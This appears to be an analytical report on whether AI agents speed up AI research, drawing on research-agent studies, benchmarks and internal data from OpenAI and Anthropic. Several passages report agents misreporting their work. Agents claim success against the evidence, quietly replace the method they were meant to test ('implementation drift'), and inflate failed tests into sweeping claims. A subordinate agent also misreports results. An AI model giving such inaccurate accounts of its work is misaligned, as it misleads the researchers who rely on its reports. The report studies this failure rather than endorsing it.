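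The large effects have fairly specific causes. GPT-4o and o1 gained most from software that stopped them quitting early. AIDE gained from a different environment for running its code, Astra from better handling of a long history, and Opus 4.5 from being moved off a scaffold that apparently suited older models. When METR and Wang and colleagues compared competent general-purpose scaffolds, they found small differences or none. Kang and colleagues also found small effects, on average, when they instructed an agent to be more rigorous.

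This gives the bottleneck claim only limited support. A bad scaffold can easily halve a model's score, so an agent's failure at a research task is weak evidence about the model until somebody has tried a better scaffold. Once the scaffold is adequate, though, a new model usually improves the score more than further work on the scaffold does. In Rodionov's table, the strongest model configuration had a baseline 62 points above the weakest, while the best scaffold added at most 26 points to any one configuration.

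Sensitivity to the scaffold can be a weakness in the model. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) found that the same base model performed very differently in different scaffolds on machine-learning tasks. It then trained the model by reinforcement learning on artificial tasks so that the skill would carry over between scaffolds. Companies that train models can instead fit a model closely to their own scaffold. The CORE-Bench team expects this to give those companies a lasting advantage over outside developers, who have to rebuild their software around each new model. If so, better scaffolds may speed up AI research without making it much easier for small teams to take part.

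## Agents set to do a whole research project

Most of the tests described so far gave an agent one piece of a research project and a score to aim for. A whole project also involves deciding what to test, judging whether the evidence is good enough and recognising when an idea has failed. If agents in an adequate scaffold can do these things, agency was the main thing missing. If they can't, something else, probably judgement, limits automation even once agents exist.

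*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides most earlier evaluations into those where a program scores the agent's result on a fixed measure and those where people review papers that AI systems wrote. Agents do much better on the first kind.

### Projects with a measurable goal

METR's RE-Bench (2024), an early test with an automatic scorer, gave agents and human experts the same seven problems in machine-learning engineering. Agents outscored the experts when both had two hours, but the experts were ahead when both had thirty-two. The agents wrote and tried code quickly, while the experts made better use of extra time.

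The models in that test are now about two years old, and newer ones do far better on comparable work. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), released in November, compared 11 agents with human-built systems on the same hardware. Its six tasks cover different parts of building an AI model. On five of them, at least one agent beat the human version.

One task was pre-training, the main training run of a language model. The score was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 12.77, and three other agents also beat the human-built reference, OLMo 2, which reached 14.17. OLMo 2 is a published model, though, so the agents may have known how its developers trained it and what other researchers learned afterwards.

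No agent beat the human version at post-training, although the three proprietary agents roughly matched it. PostTrainBench, also from 2026, tests only this task. An agent has a fixed amount of time to post-train small language models, and a program scores the models on question-answering tests. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a note on its leaderboard says that GPT-5.5 kept stopping before its time ran out and that somebody had to prompt it to continue each time. A script could easily send those prompts, so this weakness needn't hold up automation for long.

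Some projects with a measurable goal come closer to original research. In April 2026, Anthropic described agents working in parallel on "weak-to-strong" training, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents had a score to improve, which was based on the stronger model's performance. Anthropic reported that the agents did better than people had, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the human effort in the comparison was limited.

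The agent relies partly on a score to judge results, as the search programs and Karpathy's autoresearch do. Open-ended research often has no such score, or the researcher must first invent one.

### The AI Scientist

The best-known attempt to automate a whole paper is the AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Its first version (2024) was close to a fixed workflow. It started from code templates that people had written for each topic, then proposed an idea, ran experiments, wrote a paper and reviewed it.

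The second version (2025) works without the templates and uses tree search to explore experiments. Each point in the tree is one version of an experiment's code, which the system can repair or refine. It can also go back and extend another branch, so the project can continue if one branch fails. The system therefore has more freedom within an experiment, but idea generation, experiments and writing remain separate stages in a set order.

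The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, where the reviewers did not know which papers came from an AI system. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed in advance. The company Intology reported a more impressive result, a paper by its system Zochi in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, though people helped prepare the manuscript and took part in the internal review and the reply to reviewers.

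Acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. In 2014 and again in 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the accepted ones. If each weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.8^10). Selective announcement is less of a concern with Sakana's result, because the company disclosed how many papers it submitted.

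The AI Scientist can also fail because of its design. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a comparison in which every research system received the same data. Although the researchers had adapted the software of the AI Scientist's second version for the test, it still did not use the data, because its designers had built it to gather its own.

### Four attempts with little scaffolding

Trehan and Chopra, of the research group Lossfunk, tested how far models could get with simple tools and little prescribed structure. In their pipeline, six modules, all running Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated an idea, turned it into hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated results, revised the project and outlined a paper. Claude Code wrote the code and the full text of the paper. The modules shared a folder of files, and each model chose which files to read.

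The system generated up to 15 ideas in each of three fields by combining pairs of published papers. AI reviewers narrowed the list, and Trehan and Chopra picked four ideas after asking the researchers who wrote the original papers for their opinions. Three of the four projects failed, one while the code was running and two when the results came in.

One failed project was about world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action. It was meant to combine an existing world model with a new planning method. After the agent completed only 1% of the training steps, it ran into time limits and replaced the new method with a simpler, standard one. Even if the new code ran, it no longer tested the idea. Trehan and Chopra call this "implementation drift". It often began when the agent mistook a slow training run for an error.

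The models also claimed success when the evidence was against it. In one case, a model reported that the new system matched the baseline, but the baseline had scored less than 10% of its published result. Like the batch-size mistake in the learning-rate test, this faulty comparison caused no crash.

The fourth project tested a way to detect "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety training. The method measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, and the paper showed that the method fails on models with stronger safety training. The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author. Most of its four reviewers, three AI and one human, rated it a borderline accept.

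Trehan and Chopra estimate that AI did at least 95% of the experimental design, execution and writing. That figure leaves out some of the most important decisions. People chose which ideas to pursue and usually decided when to end a failing project. The pipeline had a module for deciding when to end a project, but it rarely ran because a person had already stepped in.

### Two unpublished research questions

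Kirgis and colleagues designed their study to avoid both the narrowness of automatic scoring and the noise of conference review. They found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but weren't yet public, and asked the authors to write down each paper's main research question. An agent then worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's lead authors reviewed its work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation". The agent couldn't have memorised the answer or found it online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem.

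The first question was whether a language model's persona can be split into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. For the second, the agent had to design a detector for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The detector had to warn when such a model became less accurate on new data, before anyone knew the correct answers.

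Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had $3,000 for model use, separate credits for GPUs, its own computer and full access to the web. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The agents first had five days. When both handed in papers that their own reviewer had rated below the standard for acceptance, the team gave them a sixth day, fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for clearer writing.

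The lead authors scored the papers as follows:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. The scaffold bug was the only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome. Before the study, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The lead authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to the authors' own early ideas.

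The agents ran into trouble when they tested those hypotheses. In the TabPFN run, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly based on small experiments with artificial changes to the data. It then spent the rest of the time on a paper arguing that such a detector could gain nothing from the model's internal workings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts can't show that every attempt would fail.

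As a hypothetical example, suppose one of six ideas works, but each test is so small that it has only a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. The agent would then discard the good idea four times out of five. Five independent tests of that size would raise the chance of detecting it to 67% (1 − 0.8^5). The actual agent could have run more tests, since it had 59% of its model budget left at the end.

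In the personas run, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours and try three methods. After five hours, it settled on the first method, which had produced some positive results. A fair comparison with a rival method later overturned its main claim. During the extra day, it tried one new method in a nine-hour experiment, which also failed. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports spending of $1,130 and $1,235 on the two runs.

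Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But it listed the serious objections among many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, never by starting again. David Africa, the lead reviewer of the personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

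Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. Kirgis and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that AI systems can already judge research and only have to learn to act on their judgement. They also suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers.

The logs also showed that the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and only one agent used the paid review it had been given. But the team found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. In five cases a subordinate agent misreported a result, and the main agent caught the mistake each time.

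### How far two cases can go

Two papers are a small sample, and both came from one kind of empirical research. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its sweeping negative claim. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge all this. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which might have affected the study's design and their reading of the logs.

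The researchers could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model available at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The result therefore does not show the most that AI systems could do in mid-2026, and companies have released stronger models since.

The study also had no human control, since nobody gave a skilled researcher the same question, six days and the same budget. The original authors had months and far more GPU time. A researcher working within the agents' limits might also have failed to produce a publishable paper. Kirgis and colleagues reply that each agent had only one question from its paper to answer, that the original authors helped set the computing budget, and that the agents left much of their model budget unspent. The reviewers complained about the choice of experiments rather than the number. These are good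 reasons to think that more time would not have made these two runs succeed, but they don't show how a person would have done.

Another objection is that the study measured a model together with its scaffold, the software around it. A reader made this argument in reply to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of the team. Keeping to a long-term goal, managing a budget and deciding when work is good enough might all depend on the scaffold. Two-thirds of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had also said that the scaffold might explain a failure.

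The team tried to address this by repeating the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This time, a program checked the budgets whenever the agent stopped. If money and time remained, another model reviewed the draft, and the agent had to continue. The agent now spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost nothing for a proper test of its best idea or for writing. It used a real dataset in which the data had changed over time or between settings, which was better than the artificial changes in the first run. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution.

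This rerun makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the problems. It doesn't show that the model caused them, because the second scaffold passed on nearly all the same instructions and the team spent less time refining it. Before the main runs, the team had asked Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold using the logs of two pilot runs. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, which is much the same mistake the research agents made.

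### Nearly a thousand agents on alphaXiv

A much larger experiment ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a platform where researchers discuss preprints. Thirty-five laboratories set up 936 agents, which produced 936 studies, mostly one each. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, people chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, experiments and analyses. The agents also exchanged about 9,500 messages, criticised each other's work and publicly withdrew some of their claims.

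The organisers compared 202 of these studies with similar preprints by people. The judges were two AI models, which did not know who had written what. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, a report in Russian on the technology site iXBT, gives the average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
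| Claims that match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The high scores for rigour may not be reliable. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that checking important criticisms by rerunning code and examining data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. Those cases had already attracted criticism, so the rate for all 936 studies could be much lower. But the organisers also found that reviews of the text alone missed errors in the code. AI judges may also reward careful wording more than people do. Africa complained that the agent's paper he reviewed was so heavily hedged that it obscured what the agent had done.

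The scores may understate the gap in novelty, too. The AI judges put people only 0.4 points ahead, but the organisers found that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. When agents could choose for themselves, they tended to pick small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. The laboratories' spending limits may partly explain this, since small models are cheap to study.

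The experiment appeared in a preprint, and the laboratories self-reported how much their staff had intervened. Still, its sample was far larger than those of the two shadow evaluations, and it supports the same conclusion. Agents can carry a study from hypothesis to manuscript, but they are weakest at finding something new that is worth studying.

### Scaffold, model or task

The failures in these projects have different causes, and several have more than one:

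| Failure | Likely cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist refused the data supplied | Scaffold | Its designers had built it to find its own |
| Sessions crashed and lost part of their context | Scaffold | OpenClaw had a bug that affected Anthropic's reasoning models |
| Agents stopped with money or time left | Scaffold and model | A loop made the agent continue, but it then spent its budget too fast |
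| Agents went back to outdated software libraries | Mostly model | They did so even when given current instructions |
| Agents dropped good ideas after weak tests | Probably model | Two models did so in two scaffolds, despite instructions to explore |
| Agents answered serious criticism with caveats | Probably model | They had the time and tools to start again |
| An agent turned failed attempts into a sweeping negative claim | Model and task | The task required a paper whatever the results |
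| Agents chose familiar topics | Model and perhaps task | Cheap studies suit a small budget |

The crashes were a real scaffold fault, but they don't explain the result. OpenClaw had to reset the TabPFN agent 14 times and the personas agent five times, and each agent lost some of its context with every reset. Despite the difference in resets, the two papers failed in much the same way.

One explanation for the failures of judgement is training data. Trehan and Chopra cite the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found that GPT-5 Pro suggested plausible proofs but was too confident in existing methods. Mathematicians rarely publish why an obvious approach fails, so a model has little chance to learn it. The same is true of machine learning, where most abandoned experiments never appear in a paper. A model trained on finished papers would see many good hypotheses but few examples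 of a researcher deciding that the work so far was a mistake.

If that is the cause, records of failed projects or reinforcement learning on longer projects might help. But reinforcement learning needs a reliable score, which open-ended projects lack. More reasoning seems to help somewhat. Pilot runs with reasoning switched off produced much worse writing and shallower literature reviews than the main runs, but made the same basic mistakes.

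Further tests could better separate the causes. Researchers could keep Opus 4.8 and add a program that prevents it from dropping a hypothesis until a test is large enough to detect a realistic effect. If the papers became much better, that would suggest that more of the problem came from the original scaffold. Researchers could also allow the agent to report that it had no answer, or give a person the same six days.

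### What the failures mean for each claim

The rejected papers don't count against the strict claim, because agents can be necessary without being sufficient. They don't support it much either, because nobody tested whether a fixed workflow or a search program would have done worse on the two unpublished questions. The AI Scientist comes closest to a counterexample, since programmers set the order of its main stages and one of its papers passed a workshop's review. But a workshop paper is a modest result, and the system's tree search lets results influence what it does next.

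The agents' engineering supports the practical claim better than their research does. Agents ran experiments for days with almost no technical help, which could be useful to a researcher who chose the questions and stopped bad projects early. This division of work would be about a 3 on Epoch AI's scale of automation. When given a whole open-ended project, the agents produced a few minor findings and two papers that the reviewers rejected, and there is no comparison with another arrangement on the same budget.

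These results are the least favourable to the bottleneck claim. The agents had tools, memory, reviewers, helpers and money, but they failed at decisions the scaffold left them free to make. Changing both the scaffold and the model altered how the agent spent its budget but did not improve its judgement about evidence. There were so few runs that a better scaffold could still help a great deal, but it would have to do more than keep the agent working.

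How much this matters for automated AI research depends on how much of the work is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development relies on open-ended research rather than on improving well-defined measures. In their essay, members of the team accept that agents could bring rapid gains on measurable goals such as efficiency, but doubt that these gains would lead to broad self-improvement. The pre-training result in *Singularity-Bench* is a reason to take seriously the possibility that they could. Four agents have already beaten a human-built reference on perplexity, a simple score for a central part of building a language model.

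## What OpenAI and Anthropic report from inside their research

OpenAI and Anthropic have published records of how their own staff use agents. Researchers at both companies clearly delegate far more work to agents than they did a year ago, but it is harder to establish whether this has sped up AI research.

### The move from chatbots to agents

OpenAI's staff switched to agents in about a year. Through August 2025, the average employee used less than 10% of their tokens on Codex, the company's coding agent, and ChatGPT was still the default tool. By June 2026, Codex generated 99.8% of the company's weekly output tokens, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Heavy users accounted for much of that total, but Codex's share was also above 85% for the average employee. Median Codex use in the research department was 56 times as high as in November 2025.

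Tokens are a poor measure of work, because an agent can produce a lot of them without making progress. In its September report, OpenAI also counted running time. Before June 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The November report gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes this as 11 times the level in May. The September and November figures are not directly comparable, since calendar days include weekends.

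An agent-workday also differs from a day's work by a person, because several agents may work on the same bug, and one may spend all night on an idea that a researcher would have dropped within hours. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. These figures measure how much work researchers delegate and don't show how much the agents produce.

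The September report contains some signs that the work itself changed. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a great deal over this period, so researchers could probably have run more experiments even without agents.

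### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates vary widely by type of work. This table combines figures from OpenAI's report with others relayed in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), another iXBT article:

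| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users (inference) | 25% |

Agents do best at monitoring or explaining things, and worst at building components that other systems depend on. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives averages for August to October that fit this pattern: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

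According to OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier, itself an agent, judged whether each of these tasks had succeeded, and the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out can change the reported success rate a lot. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are uncertain, the reported rate is 30 out of 65, or 46%, while the true rate could be anything from 30% to 65%. If uncertain outcomes became more or less common over the year, the trend would shift too.

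A change in what researchers delegate could also raise the rates, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference coding. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of its tasks, its overall success rate rises from about 30% to about 47%, although the agent is no better at either kind of task. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove this problem, because a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour coding task fall into the same group.

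The mix of tasks did change. In January, agents at OpenAI mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and monitoring, the two tasks with the highest success rates, had grown notably. But researchers may also hand over harder problems as they come to trust the agents, which would lower the rates and hide real improvement. OpenAI reports that researchers delegated higher-level and longer tasks more often. The company could settle this by running its March and October agents on the same set of past tasks.

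From January to July, researchers stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks counted as successful. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon is still useful, but someone has to notice when it does.

### Where the ideas come from

OpenAI also asked researchers where the core ideas behind its recent models came from. Pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and said models had helped carry them out. Infobae reports that some pre-training researchers developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

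These accounts are from memory, and it is hard to divide credit for an idea that emerges in conversation. Still, they agree with OpenAI's usage data, in which very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. They also agree with the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents handled the engineering well but chose badly among hypotheses. One of the OpenAI researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

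Anthropic tried to measure this kind of judgement in *When AI builds itself*. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It gave Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which had access to how the session ended, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better. It rated Opus 4.5's step better 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, an early-2026 model, 64% of the time.

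But Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that replaced the researcher would have to decide at both kinds of moment. If the researcher goes wrong at one step in ten, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion at about 24% of steps (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). So the test is good evidence that models are improving as advisers, but much weaker evidence that one could direct a project alone.

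### Anthropic's code and what it implies

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from low single digits before the company previewed Claude Code in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

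Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what an eightfold rise in code means for research. He assumed each line was as good as before and applied standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at Anthropic. Others at METR disagree with him.

The answer depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else that research requires. In one common economic formula, which may differ from the ones Kwa used,

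research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

where a is the weight of coding in research. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^a. That is 2.8 if a is a half, 2 if it is a third and 1.5 if it is a fifth.

The result changes if every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If half of a researcher's time used to go into coding, even instant code could only double the number of projects and the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise would require coding to have taken at least seven-eighths of the time. If it took less, staff must have written less valuable code or moved to projects that need more code. One reader who replied to Kwa thought programmers could now test more ideas, and more easily, but found good ones about as often as before.

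Anthropic gives an example of work that would not otherwise have happened. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Since nobody was going to spend four years on those errors, Anthropic's gain was the value of the fixes, not four years of saved research.

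METR (2026) drew the same distinction when it surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year. It asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how long the same tasks would have taken without it. A researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. The speed-up is large, but the dashboard may be worth only a little more than the simple chart the researcher would have made without AI.

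### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's automation index covers more of the job than writing code. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. This is close to a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. No task that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people. The share Claude led was under 1% in February, according to Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company says it used its own models to make the ratings.

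Measurement error alone would not easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A company could let Claude lead a quarter of its tasks and make no faster progress if those tasks had never been bottlenecks.

### What staff believe about their own speed

Anthropic staff give much higher estimates of their own gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees in research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. By October, in informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model put the average at around 12 times, which The Indian Express describes as double the figure from a few months earlier.

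There are good reasons to discount these numbers. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and thought it provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between what developers believed and what happened is still a reason for caution.

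Outside estimates are lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before Mythos was announced, estimates a speed-up of about 1.6 times in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic. Agents help most with the engineering part of the job, so research as a whole may have sped up by less.

### Whether the models improve faster

If agents speed up research, the models should improve faster. METR looked for this in its assessment of Anthropic, with access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

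The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers that share very uncertain. If the share applies to the increase in the growth rate, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without that contribution, progress would have been about 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI raised the pace by a factor of about 1.6.

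This is the best available evidence that the change has gone beyond delegation. The acceleration roughly coincides with the move to agents, but, as with the rise in Anthropic's code output, the models also improved over the same period, and METR's estimate covers the effect of AI as a whole. Infobae reports that staff told METR they used AI mainly as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part. The speed-up therefore came largely from people working with agents rather than from agents working alone.

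METR lists several reasons for doubt. The index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. METR's own staff disagreed about some of the evidence, and before publication Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. He may be right, but because of the cuts, outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

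Anthropic's estimates had been rising before METR published its estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi cites estimates of at least 1.5 times from the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7 times from a later document for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 times is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Based on public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged.

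This may help explain why Epoch AI's index shows no such doubling. The index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI reports 16.4 points a year for its own models since August 2025, which is only 17% more. Even that difference may not be real, because OpenAI uses a different mix of benchmarks, including some it developed, and its models score higher on its own version of the index than on Epoch AI's. Epoch AI also tracks the best models from any company, whereas METR studied one company, which could be catching up with its rivals without the best models overall improving any faster.

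Agent time per researcher at OpenAI grew elevenfold between May and October, while the company's index has not grown nearly as much. Some delay is to be expected, because the models that benefit from this year's experiments may not appear until next year. But if most of the work delegated to agents has been removing a real constraint on progress, the index should rise more before long.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

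The pace of research will keep rising only if each improvement in the models speeds up research enough to offset the next improvement being harder to find. For example, if a 10% faster pace produces models that speed up research by another 5%, and each later gain is also half the one before, the total gain levels off at about 20%. If each round adds at least as much as the one before, the pace keeps rising.

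METR saw no evidence of significant obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But it said that it had no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the review. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. The blogger thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One year of faster progress at one company is not enough to show whether gains will grow or shrink from one round of improvement to the next.

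### Computing power as the limit

A shortage of processors could also limit AI research, in which case neither agents nor better models would speed it up much. OpenAI suggests in its September report that this limit may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. A researcher with 16 agents can prepare many more experiments than one with none, but the experiments still have to share a cluster.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if ideas and code were plentiful and processors were scarce. But teams may also have filled the gap with lower-value work.

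OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. A typical respondent therefore valued agents highly, but would not have given up most of the team's computing power to keep them.

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, but steady growth in compute could still have produced much of the progress before and after the pace changed. Agents also use processors, so a company that runs more agents may have fewer processors left for training. Anthropic expects that if AI systems ever build their own successors, the supply of compute would largely determine how fast they improve.

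### The comparison nobody has reported

OpenAI's switch to agents is decent evidence for the practical claim that agents are the quicker or cheaper way to automate AI research. Staff had both a chatbot and an agent and moved nearly all their work to the agent, at a cost that would be hard to justify if the agents were useless. This is better evidence than a company's plans because it reflects what researchers did with tools they had already tried.

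This evidence doesn't show that agents were necessary or how much they added. Neither company reports what its researchers would have achieved with the same models in fixed workflows or search programs. METR's 80% figure covers every use of AI at Anthropic, not only agents. In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. Those options differed in the age of the model as well as in whether a person was involved, so the poll can't isolate the value of letting the model choose its own steps.

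Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats, with the goal and the correctness checks fixed in advance. A search program in the style of AlphaEvolve could do the same job, so Anthropic could start by running Mythos Preview both ways with the same amount of computing power and comparing the results.

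Finding out whether everyday research tasks require agents would take a randomised trial. OpenAI could randomly assign each delegated task to an agent or to a fixed workflow that uses the same model, then have people grade the results without knowing which was used. That would work well for launching a training run, where a failure usually shows within hours. It would be much harder for decisions about what to study, because their value may not be clear until the next model is finished.
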